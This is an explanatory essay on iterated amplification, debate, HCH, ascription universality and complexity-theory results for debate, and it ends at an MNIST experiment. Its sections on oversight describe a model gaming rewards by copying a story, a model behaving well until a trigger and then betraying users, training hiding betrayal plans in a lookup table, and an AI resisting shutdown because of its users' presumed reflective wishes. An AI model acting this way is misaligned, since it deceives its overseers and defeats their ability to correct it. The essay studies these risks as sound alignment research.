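# Can iterated amplification and debate keep aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI?

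## What the standard asks, and how amplification and debate work

Iterated amplification and debate are two proposals for training AI systems on questions too hard for the people who train them. In both, people use AI to help them judge AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and colleagues there published a paper on each in 2018. Both proposals aim for AI that is aligned, meaning it tries to do what its users want, and competitive, meaning it is about as capable and as cheap as AI built without such care. Competitiveness matters because careful people will probably not be the only ones building AI.

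### The strategy-stealing assumption

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One hopeful view, based on symmetry, is that the humans should expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. If they split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group does whatever the AI does to gain influence, then nothing distinguishes the AI from any of the groups. Each of the hundred parties therefore ends up with a hundredth of the influence on average.

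Jessica Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and possibly on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping players only swaps their shares. Suppose a coalition in a symmetric game has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows its rivals' policy, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact is. Taylor proves this by dividing the coalition into k − 1 teams, each with as many players as the rivals have, and letting any leftover players act as they like. Each team draws its actions independently from the rivals' policy. By symmetry, each team has the same expected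 share as the rivals, so the rivals can expect at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives the 99-to-1 case.

The teams don't have to coordinate with one another, which helps because large groups coordinate badly. But the guarantee is modest. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the shares. The coalition also has to know the rival's policy in a form it can reuse, which Taylor calls a major problem. The right way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation and what it already has. The coalition would therefore have to copy how the rival turns a situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that from the rival's behaviour.

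Christiano took up the argument in 2019 and named its premise the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use people can decide later. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI built to make paperclips already has a fixed goal. If the paperclip AI starts by buying chip factories, an aligned AI can buy chip factories too and hold them until its users decide how to use them.

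The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the second player's winning strategy. Christiano uses the term more loosely, to mean that an aligned AI is just as good as its rival at working out for itself what to do. An AI that only copied its rival's moves would always be one move late, which would be fatal against a rival that plans to strike first.

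Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then looks for exceptions. He lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, an unaligned AI might threaten to release an engineered plague, a threat that would not work well against a machine, or it might take risks with the planet that cautious people would refuse. Some readers of the list have concluded that the assumption is false. They may be right about the world as a whole, but no method of training AI can do much about most of the items. A training method can address the first, which Christiano also considers the most important: people may learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. If every smart AI wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

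This gives alignment research a lower target than it might otherwise have. The AI has to be compatible with strategy-stealing, so that its users can gain flexible influence as effectively as an unaligned AI could in their position, but it does not have to work out what would be good for humanity. This requirement is the competitiveness standard. It leaves aside the possibility that the 99% stop the 1% by agreement or by force. An aligned system that falls slightly short of the standard may still find plenty of users, but one that falls far short tempts everyone to do without alignment.

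### Three questions

Dividing the standard into three questions makes the disputes about amplification and debate easier to follow, though Christiano does not divide it himself.

Does the overseer know what the unaligned model would know? The overseer is the person, or the person helped by AI systems, who judges and trains a model. Suppose a model has picked up from shipping records that a certain port will matter a great deal in five years. An unaligned AI could use that. If the overseer has no way of finding it out, though, training may well reward plans that ignore the port. (Christiano's later term for knowledge that an overseer cannot get at is inaccessible information.)

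The resulting system must also act as well as an unaligned AI, and knowledge alone doesn't guarantee that. A beginner at chess may see that the other player is taking the better squares and still not know how to respond. Similarly, an overseer might learn all about the port but reward only plans that a human can follow from beginning to end, and these could be worse than the plans an unaligned AI would find.

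The standard also covers overhead, which includes additional computation, human time and delay. A committee of a million experts that deliberated for a day over every decision might do very well on knowledge and judgment, but a faster rival would act before it finished.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Ordinary training struggles with the first of these questions. People can train a model by showing it what to do or by scoring what it does, but neither works once a task is too big for a person to perform or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Developers could train a model on how its policies turn out, but learning would be slow because the results can take years to arrive. They could instead score something easy to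 measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable model may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Amplification is based on the idea that a person with enough help could judge such things after all. Christiano's idealised version of that person is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a woman has a question, a day to answer it, and a machine that will answer any question she types in. The machine answers exactly as she would if she had a day and the same machine. In effect, each of her questions goes to a copy of her, who can put questions to further copies, and so on. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree runs six levels below the top, it holds 1,111,111 people, each thinking for a day. Nobody can build this, but it defines what a sensible person would conclude with almost unlimited help, and it is the limit that amplification is meant to approach.

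For an ordinary example, take a bicycle maker that can buy the firm supplying its frames for 10 million dollars. The person at the top of the tree might split the decision up like this:

- What are the supplier's profits from its other customers worth?
- What would the bicycle maker save by making its own frames?
  - What does it pay for a frame now?
  - What does a frame cost the supplier?
- What could go wrong?
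  - Would any large customer leave after the sale?
    - Does that customer's contract allow it to leave?

Suppose the answer to the first question is 7 million and the answer to the second is 5 million, for a total of 12 million, so the company should buy. But in the third branch, someone finds that 4 of the 7 million depends on a customer that also makes bicycles and does not want to buy frames from a competitor. Its contract lets it leave if the supplier changes owners. Without that customer, the supplier is worth only 8 million to the buyer, and the company should not buy. The person at the top gets this answer without seeing the contract, which was read by someone who did not need to know anything about the takeover.

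Iterated amplification replaces the copies of the human with copies of a model and improves the model as it goes along. Call the human H and the model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify for the combined system of H working with several copies of the current X. Training then involves four processes:

1. H takes a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the answer, puts another, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question. The computer records each decision.
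2. A second model learns from these records to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. This stand-in for H, together with copies of X, answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns to give those same answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

All four run in parallel. The last is distillation, in which one fast model learns to reproduce what the slow combination of human and models does. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the human teacher shows how a task breaks down into simpler ones, instead of supplying the usual labelled examples or reward function.

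At first X answers at random and can't help H, so it can learn only what H can do alone, such as reading a clause in a contract. Once X can read clauses, H can delegate that step when working out whether a customer would leave, and X soon learns to answer that larger question too. H with X's help stays slightly ahead of X alone, and X "chases this moving target". If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. Distillation discards the tree of subquestions, however, so X may reach the team's answers by an entirely different method.

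One of the toy problems in the 2018 paper illustrates the mechanism. A fixed shuffle rearranges up to 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after, say, 40 shuffles. H can look up what a single shuffle does. H can also find where an item is after 40 shuffles by asking where it is after 20, then asking where an item starting from that place would be after 20 more. X first learns the answers for two and three shuffles, which H can work out unaided. H uses those answers to work out four to seven shuffles, which X then learns, and the doubling continues up to 63. The experiments showed that the loop can work without anyone supplying the right answers to the full questions. Because H was a short hand-written program, they did not test whether people can split up the questions they care about.

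The loop resembles the way DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a network suggests moves, a slow search built on the network finds better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, whose rules determine the winner, amplification has no outside score. The only standard for a good answer is how H combines the smaller answers, so X has to learn H's goals as well as H's competence.

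X can also learn from the helped human by producing answers that the human rates highly, and I think this option is important.

The choice affects whether the system can perform as well as an unaligned one. A model that imitates its teacher cannot do better than the teacher in any one round, while a model that maximises ratings can find answers nobody would have written, some of which may have no merit except that they rate well. When Christiano described HCH in 2016, he said he did not know whether either version would match the ability of the underlying learning method. His intuition was that the rating version probably could and the imitating version probably could not.

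### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better (*AI safety via debate*, 2018). Debate still uses a tree of questions, but no human has to explore it.

In a debate, two AIs are given a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be told to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as possible. Since human judges are slow and expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and decide most of the debates.

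In the bicycle maker example, Alice, the first debater, argues that the company should buy the supplier because it would pay 10 million dollars for 12 million dollars of value. Bob argues that it should not, because 4 million of that value depends on one customer who will leave. Alice replies that the customer's contract has three years to run. Bob quotes the clause that lets the customer end the contract if the supplier changes owner. The judge reads the clause, Alice has no rebuttal, and Bob wins.

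The judge has seen only one path through the tree. Nobody discussed what a frame costs, for example. The unexplored branches still affect the outcome, because Alice would have used a better reply if she had one and Bob would have raised a more serious problem if he knew of one. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two Go professionals play. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can see who won, which is evidence about who is stronger. For a short debate to provide this kind of evidence, its rules have to be stricter than those of ordinary conversation. Refuting one of the other side's points is enough to win, and a debater who changes the subject concedes, so Alice cannot switch from discussing the customer to praising the supplier's factory.

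The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical matter. If they are right, the best policy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and a well-trained Alice would have opened with "don't buy". Users want that opening answer, and after training they can take it and skip the debate.

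Debate also requires less of the human in one respect. The person at the top of the tree had to think to ask what could go wrong, but the judge doesn't, because Bob has a strong incentive to look for the flaw. This could matter a lot where the right subquestion is too hard for a human to come up with. Irving and colleagues note, though, that training the questioner as an adversary could give amplification the same benefit.

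### Why either might keep pace

An overseer who doesn't improve along with the models will eventually lose track of what they are doing. Amplification addresses this by building the overseer partly out of copies of the model, so that each better model makes the overseer better informed when judging the next one. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies don't have to collaborate efficiently, because even if ten together do only 10% better than one alone, their answers are still worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics that slow down human teams.

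The loop must meet two further conditions to produce systems that are very capable and still aligned. First, neither amplification nor distillation can introduce aims that the human does not share, since later rounds would inherit them. Second, a person who can delegate to enough assistants, with enough time, must be able to solve anything a much smarter mind could solve. This second condition is an assumption about how human thinking works, and it may be false. The hope that the overseer, with this help, will know everything the model knows is a more demanding version of the same assumption. Christiano calls the relevant property ascription universality.

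In debate the judge does not need to improve, because the critic does. Both debaters can run on the same network, so a better liar faces a better critic, and the judge only has to be good enough to settle the small point on which they finally disagree. Any kind of network can play, and Irving and colleagues hope that well-trained debaters will be about as strong as AI trained without safety measures. They acknowledge that winning a debate about an answer may take more capacity than knowing the answer, in which case a debater would be weaker than an ordinary model of the same size. Their main reply is that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, and that a strong enough model might well learn to do it even without being trained to debate.

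## The case that an amplified overseer can know everything a model knows

An overseer helped by copies of the model won't necessarily know everything the model knows. For example, the copies' answers might never include the port from the shipping records, perhaps because nobody thought to ask about it.

Christiano's 2019 essay *Towards formalizing universality* contains his main case that an overseer could avoid this. He asked whether a large enough team of humans could carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond human understanding. Roughly, a question-answering system is ascription universal, or universal for short, if we would trust its answers over any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to the computation it has to keep up with. Christiano called the definition preliminary and gave it an awkward name to leave better names free for better definitions.

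### What a computation believes

We call the question-answering system A and the computation C. A might be HCH or a debate, and C might be the training of a neural network. We find out what A believes by asking it and taking its answers at face value.

That doesn't work for C, which may not use language at all, or may give false answers. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what C does. If a chess program plays as though it wants to win, we can infer what it would have to believe about the position for its moves to make sense. If a program prints 1 when given 7,919, and would have printed 0 if that number were not prime, then in this sense it knows that 7,919 is prime. We can also attribute beliefs to one part of a program, or two sets of beliefs to a system that answers differently in English and Spanish.

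A has to compete with the results of all these methods, whether or not they reveal what C "really" believes. This includes strange methods, such as treating the chess program as if it were trying to pass for a human. The main restriction is that the method of crediting beliefs must not itself do the hard work of figuring out what's true. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be silly to credit it with knowing the theorem.

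### When one set of beliefs dominates another

Christiano defines "better informed" by whom an observer, such as the person deciding whether to use the system, would trust. He does not require A to have a more accurate estimate than C of every quantity, because no system could manage that. Even learning a true fact makes some estimates worse. If you learn that a company's sales rose, you will probably raise your estimate of its profits, which may have fallen.

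Write E for the observer's expectations, E1 for the overseer's and E2 for the model's. From the observer's point of view, E1 epistemically dominates E2 if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

No matter what the observer learns about what the overseer and the model believe, the observer's best guess at X should be the same as the observer's best guess at the overseer's estimate of X.

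Suppose X is the number of containers, in millions, that the port will handle in five years. The observer hears that the overseer's estimate is 6 and the model's is 9. If the overseer dominates the model, the observer expects 6. Dominance fails if hearing about the 9 would move the observer to 7, because the observer then thinks the model may know something the overseer has missed. The observer may instead hear only that the model's estimate is higher, and think the overseer's is equally likely to be 4 or 8. If the overseer dominates the model, the observer should again expect 6, the average of the two.

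The overseer still can't ignore the model. If the model has good evidence for its 9, an overseer that dominates it will have raised its own estimate to account for that evidence.

A property is "nice", roughly, if someone could confirm it by checking a limited number of the estimates to limited precision. Exact information can produce paradoxes when X is about the overseer's own estimate. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below a half, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the exact estimate then knows that it is wrong. Christiano regards limited precision as the minimum restriction that could avoid such paradoxes.

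Dominance also depends on where beliefs come from. If two programs give the same correct estimate, one from a long calculation and the other because somebody typed in a guess, the observer might trust only the calculation. So the overseer doesn't have to match every lucky guess. But the observer has some reason to trust a program that training has selected for answering thousands of questions correctly. If that program's inner workings also imply things nobody has asked about, the overseer has to know those too.

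### How large the overseer has to be

No fixed overseer A can dominate every computation, because there is always a larger one that knows more. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with its task and writes A[C] for the version that has to dominate the computation C.

How fast the overseer's budget must grow matters for competitiveness. Christiano wants a version of HCH with a budget of kn to dominate the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. If k is 10, a computation that takes a million steps needs an overseer that takes ten million. If the overseer needed n² steps instead, it would take a trillion, and careful developers could not keep up. Christiano compares his target to a universal computer, which can run any other computer's programs with only a modest slowdown.

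He distinguishes an idealised version of universality from a practical one. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and the system can search perfectly for the best answer or argument. For example, HCH could rate how informative a piece of advice is for answering a question. A perfect search would go through every possible piece of advice about as long as the description of C, and HCH would answer using the best. This search could find methods that no human would have thought of, because the human only has to recognise good advice.

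Real systems can't search perfectly, so in the practical version A[C] can use C itself as a hint. Developers might train the debaters alongside the model and let them share its weights (the numbers learned in training) and activations (the numbers the network computes for each input). The debaters might also cite individual training examples. Alternatively, HCH might use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network is computing.

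Christiano did not expect any practical version to be universal unless the corresponding idealised version was. He also thought none of the practical versions he listed would work without additional ideas. He focused on the idealised version to understand what universality requires before worrying about algorithms.

### Four tests of what HCH could learn

In most of his examples, Christiano imagines a C that searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of old questions, and then uses f to answer new ones. This is a simple picture of machine learning. HCH is given f and the old questions, and has to learn everything that f can reasonably be said to believe.

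**Deduction.** The easiest case is an f that reasons from explicit rules. Suppose f predicts poker hands partly from the rule that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. HCH can follow f's deductions and check how well the rule explains past games. Suppose HCH initially gives the rule a 1% chance of being true. If the records of those games are a thousand times more likely if the rule is true than if it is false, Bayes' theorem raises that chance to about 91%. HCH can then use the rule to reach the same conclusions as f.

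**Physical simulation.** Suppose that f predicts events by simulating a room atom by atom, and that Alice and Bob are in the room. The simulation might reasonably count as knowing that Alice is about to lose her temper, but it contains only the positions and movements of atoms. HCH can check that the physics is right, the same way it checked the poker rule, but that check doesn't show which atoms make up Alice.

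HCH needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis to link the low-level facts in a model to facts that people care about. One such hypothesis might be that a particular cluster of atoms is Alice and that a certain pattern within it is anger. HCH can test the hypothesis by seeing whether it explains other things, such as when Alice shouts. Christiano hopes that finding the hypothesis won't be much harder than finding the simulation was. The search selected the simulation because it gave correct answers about things like Alice's behaviour, so the simulation must already contain part of the link.

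**Alien reasoning.** Christiano then invents a method that no human would use. Suppose f has to give the chance that the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square table in which each row and the column with the same number stand for the same yes-or-no fact, but the program doesn't label the facts. If row 0 stands for the market rising and row 1 for a cut in interest rates, the entry in row 0, column 1 represents the chance that both happen, and the entry in row 1, column 1 represents the chance of a rate cut.

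The numbers must be consistent with each other. For example, if facts 1 and 2 jointly imply fact 3, the chance of 1 and 2 can't be greater than the chance of 1 and 3. The table must also be positive semidefinite, which means no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative expected square. Many tables meet these conditions, so the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from the whole table, and reports the entry in row 0, column 0.

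If f forecasts the market well, the other entries probably contain useful information too. A 0.7 in row 1, column 1 would mean a 70% chance of a rate cut, and an unaligned AI could trade on that. An overseer that knows only that f makes good forecasts would not know that the 0.7 concerns interest rates.

Christiano would rather HCH look for the best explanation of f's success than rely on the mathematical argument for why such tables tend to be accurate. That argument could be much harder to find than f, and other methods may work well without a neat argument for them. One possible explanation is that the table fits a proposed labelling of its rows and also, by coincidence, makes good forecasts. Another is that the real world tends to resemble tables with large determinants when the rows are labelled that way. The second explanation accounts for both the fit and the forecasts, so it may be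 simpler, and HCH would then come to trust the labels. Christiano calls this discussion speculative, partly because he had no formal theory of Bayesian reasoning that would apply to it.

The simulation and the table both depend heavily on the bridging hypothesis. The correct hypothesis has to be more plausible than its rivals, or the overseer will misread the model. The overseer will also need too much compute if the correct hypothesis is hard to find.

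Even if every answer that has been checked was true, HCH might conclude either that f's answers are true in general or that they are true only when someone can check them. One commenter worried that HCH could give the narrower conclusion almost half of the probability, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano questioned that figure and thought errors in unchecked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless f was telling the truth to win trust that it planned to exploit. In that case, an overseer would have to know about something inside f that its answers don't reveal.

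**A process that designs another process.** People often trust new computer code after only a few tests because they understand why it should work. A capable AI might likewise use f to design a new way of reasoning, g, that has hardly any record to judge it by. Christiano argues that we trust g because we trust f and f trusts g. If HCH already dominates f, it knows f's reasons for expecting g to work, and it can use everything f knows when it tries to dominate g. He was tentatively optimistic about this case, and much more worried about opaque methods, like the table, that "just work".

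### From knowing to overseeing

An overseer that is smarter than a model can still reward it for the wrong things. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that rewards work properly only if the model can't foresee errors in the overseer's estimate of how good an action is, and being smarter overall doesn't ensure this.

Suppose a model has to write original stories. It writes nine, each worth 5 points, and the overseer scores them correctly. It copies a tenth story from an obscure book. The copy is worth 1 point, but the overseer hasn't read the book and gives it 8. The overseer may know far more about literature than the model does, but the model will still learn to copy from training.

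A universal overseer would know about the book because the model does. Christiano turns this into a general argument. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is, and let the reward be the overseer's estimate of it, r = E1[U(a)]. The model chooses a1 over a2 because a1 gets a higher reward, which means the overseer's estimate of U(a1) − U(a2) is positive. Let X in the dominance formula be this difference. An observer who trusts the overseer must then also expect X to be positive, so the observer expects the model to have picked the better action.

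The observer has to keep trusting the overseer even after learning what the model believes. Otherwise the argument would fail for the copied story, because an observer who learned that the model knew about the book would stop believing the score of 8.

The argument also assumes that the model always picks the action that would get the higher reward, which may not hold once training ends. A model might behave well until it sees that someone has factored a particular enormous number, and then act against its users. During training, it might not know anything about what it would do then. Christiano would therefore also train an adversary to look for situations in which the model behaves unacceptably. The adversary wouldn't have to factor the number, because it could describe a world in which someone has.

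Judging actions beyond the judge's own ability is still a central problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a person trying to evaluate one of AlphaGo's moves. The amplified oversight it describes could use a form of debate, though people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

If the overseer knows everything the model knows, strategy-stealing becomes much easier. Suppose an unaligned AI would buy the land around a port because it had worked out that the port will become important. A universal overseer training an AI to gain flexible influence would know this too, so it would give a high score to buying the land. The aligned AI could then search for plans just as well as its rival and judge them with the same information.

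### Can people use strategies they don't understand?

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that an AI could both defer to its user and compete in this way. Users make mistakes, such as failing to understand a complicated strategy well enough to use it. Seeing that a rival is gathering something valuable may not help them, just as it doesn't help the beginner at chess. The beginner could keep up by letting a program that plays to win choose every move, but then the beginner's own ideas about how to play would no longer matter.

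Christiano replied that the AI people actually used would learn what is valuable from an even smarter system, not from an unaided human. That system's valuations would reflect everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are helpful. The user would only need to want flexible influence and to want to stay in control of it, without having to say "start a car company".

Dai thought Christiano was switching between two pictures of what the AI would do. In Christiano's earlier writing, AI followed much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug, and that kind of AI seemed safer but not competitive. Christiano answered that the designs Dai had in mind were candidates for the distillation step, and that he had never meant them to exceed the overseer's abilities.

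Dai later pointed out that a person can take part in evaluating a plan without understanding all of it, which helps to explain the reply. An AI that acts only on plans its user understands can't steal a superhuman strategy, but one that acts on plans an amplified overseer rates highly might. This answers Dai's objection if the overseer is universal. Otherwise, the overseer may miss the value of the port just as the user would.

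The reply also has a drawback. Christiano wants the AI to follow what its users would prefer on reflection, which can differ from what they ask for now. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist being turned off because it thinks its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that whether the AI accepts correction would depend on people's considered preferences, and suggested that we might want to make it accept correction regardless.

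### Whose trust, and in which beliefs?

Dominance depends on the observer. If you have just thought of a random number, HCH can't be universal from your point of view unless it knows the number. A debate might be universal for you if you judge it, but not if a stranger does, unless you think the stranger knows everything you do. Christiano accepts that engineers might therefore trust an AI that its users, who know different things, do not trust, and he thinks this is true of any product.

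Christiano was less comfortable with limiting people in HCH to short, simple questions. He favours such limits because a person who might receive any message could behave badly. But a person who sees so little can't use everything they know, so HCH could be universal only from the point of view of an observer with similarly reduced knowledge. He imagines showing someone that they would expect good results from an AI if they knew little chemistry. He thinks they should be fairly pleased, even though the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist could have predicted. But he also said that a good definition of universality wouldn't lead to such conclusions.

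A more basic worry is that the observer may be wrong to trust the overseer. Christiano replies that we worry about AI because we have reasons to expect something bad to happen, and that a technique which removes those reasons deals with the worry. The observer must keep trusting the overseer whatever the observer learns about the two systems' beliefs, which makes this a stronger answer than if the observer only had to be unaware of any problem. For example, if C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor and has good reason to think the backdoor will work, A[C] must know about it. C could still succeed by luck if it relied on an assumption that A[C] had considered silly.

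Philosophers have studied a weaker condition than dominance, called total trust, and even that is hard to meet. If you totally trust an expert and learn that their estimate of something is at least 6, you should expect at least 6 yourself. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) takes this principle from Dorst and colleagues. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that to be willing to leave every possible decision to an AI, you must totally trust its expectations, and that people rarely have grounds for this even when the AI shares their goals. Dominance requires at least this much trust, and the trust must also hold after you hear what a rival believes.

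The definition is also incomplete because nobody has said exactly which ways of crediting a system with beliefs are reasonable. One commenter argued that we can't infer a system's beliefs from its outputs without first deciding how irrational it is. Christiano replied that he doesn't need to find the one correct set of beliefs, since A has to beat every reasonable set and arbitrary ones are easy to beat. That helps with arbitrary sets, but not with the simulated room. If the simulation doesn't count as knowing that Alice is angry, a universal overseer can miss her anger too, but if it counts as knowing everything that follows from the positions of the atoms, universality may be impossible.

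Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a different loophole. Training might search for ways to betray the user and store the results in a network as a kind of lookup table. Because the table only matches inputs to outputs, we might not credit it with any beliefs about betrayal, and an overseer could dominate it without noticing the danger. The overseer therefore has to dominate the whole training process, not just the finished model. Christiano agreed and said his examples were meant to cover training. This makes the overseer's job much larger, which is one reason to train the overseer alongside the model.

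Hubinger also suggested defining universality by comparing a system with itself. Under this definition, a system is universal if the beliefs it states contain as much information as any other beliefs we could attribute to it. Christiano thought this approach was probably better in the long run, but harder to use in the arguments he wanted to make.

### Harmful reasoning inside HCH

HCH itself might also become dangerous. In a tree of, say, 10^100 people, ideas could spread because they are good at spreading, even if they are false or harmful. Selection among ideas on that scale could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. A harmful process might then run on the messages people pass to one another, even though everyone in the tree means well.

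Christiano proposes a defence called the Filter. When HCH answers a question, the Filter takes the full record of subquestions and answers and looks for the best argument that something is wrong with it. It then decides, given that argument, whether the record is harmful. The Filter does this three times, and if it finds the record harmful at least twice, the system withholds the answer. The Filter relies on a version of HCH whose own answers must also pass through a Filter.

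The proposal depends on universality. If a harmful process can defeat HCH, in some sense it knows why its attack will work, so a Filter that dominates the process should know this too.

The Filter could also fail, and it needs a bigger budget than the computation it checks. Suppose a computation with budget n has a chance ε of becoming harmful, and the Filter needs a budget of kn, which gives each check a chance kε of failing. With k = 10 and ε = 0.0001, each check fails one time in a thousand, ten times as often as the original computation. But the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three checks fail. The rough formula k²ε² puts that chance at one in a million, and counting all three possible pairs of checks raises it to about three in a million. Without the Filter, HCH fails one time in ten thousand.

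These numbers depend on the checks failing independently. If a particular question reliably corrupts HCH, it may corrupt all three checks at once, in which case repeating them won't help. Christiano hopes, but did not prove, that a harmful process built out of well-meaning people would take up only a small part of any computation. A small Filter might then be able to recognise the process while being too small to run it.

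### What people have proved since

Nobody has proved that HCH, debate or any other scheme is universal, and no later work appears to have completed Christiano's definition. But several results have a similar form.

One of them, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), predates the definition and studies a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Its Self-Trust theorem shows that the reasoner comes to trust its future beliefs. Conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above 70%, the reasoner eventually gives that statement a probability of at least about 70%. As in Christiano's definition, the reasoner can know those future beliefs only to limited precision, and the version of the theorem with exact knowledge is false. But the theorem covers a reasoner's trust in itself, while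 an overseer has to deal with a network that may reason quite differently from the overseer.

Christiano and his co-authors later studied heuristic estimators, which estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that may fall short of proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a property called iterated estimation. If an estimator answers 90.5 given one argument, its estimate of what it would answer after seeing a second argument should also be 90.5. The equation closely resembles the one for dominance, but it compares an estimator with a better-informed version of itself and doesn't provide a way to find out what someone else's model knows.

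*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) comes closer to the overseer's situation. It models amplified oversight as giving a human a translation of the AI's concepts, and shows that this translation removes the ambiguity in the human's feedback. The result depends on the assumption that the translation already exists, whereas Christiano's bridging hypotheses were supposed to find it.

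The gap between idealised and practical versions also remains. For debate, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier theory shows when a winning strategy gives the correct answer, but not whether training can find that strategy.

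## The case that debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions

Computer scientists have studied which questions debate could settle, and have proved that in their models a judge can pick the right winner even if it is far weaker than the debaters. The proofs come from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computers need to answer different kinds of questions. If the results carry over to real AI systems, developers could train a model on questions far beyond their own abilities without making it weaker than an unaligned one.

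### Time, memory and taking turns

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a program needs grows with the length of the question. A program runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is the number of symbols in the question. Theorists usually use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible". When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

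Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program that reads a debate and answers yes or no. By itself, this judge can settle only a class of questions called P. If one AI supplies evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, a class called NP. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication.

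A second AI helps when no single piece of evidence is enough. Suppose Alice shows the judge a bicycle frame design and says it is the cheapest that passes a safety test. The judge can check the price and the test result, but can't check that no cheaper design passes. Bob wins if he can show the judge one that does. If Bob is able to find such a design whenever one exists, his failure to find one means Alice is right. The judge compares at most two designs, though there may be billions.

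Each extra turn lets the debaters settle a more complicated kind of question. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can run for an extremely long time with little memory because it can reuse that memory. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits goes through 2^100 values before it repeats.

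Taking turns is powerful because each round can halve the part of a computation that the debaters disagree about. Suppose Alice says what a computer's memory will contain after 2^100 steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob has to say which half of the run she has got wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

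Irving and colleagues also apply the method to counting primes. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. She has to divide her total between two ranges, and says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second range.
2. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second range again.
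3. Alice says there is one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the latter.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only added small numbers and tested one number for primality. With 2^200 numbers instead of 16, the debate would take 200 rounds. If Alice had given the right total, Bob would have had no winning reply.

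For any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the right answer wins if both sides play perfectly. Amplification has the same reach in theory, because a tree of subquestions with polynomial depth can also answer any question in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues conclude that, at least in theory, debate could be limited by the models' capacity and our ability to train them rather than by the judge's weakness, which is what the competitiveness standard requires. But they call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

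The example also shows how capable Bob must be for the theorem to apply. To choose the right half every time, he has to know how many primes it contains. For 200-bit numbers, the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 steps, which no computer could carry out.

### An early experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate before language models were good enough to argue, so they used images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits.

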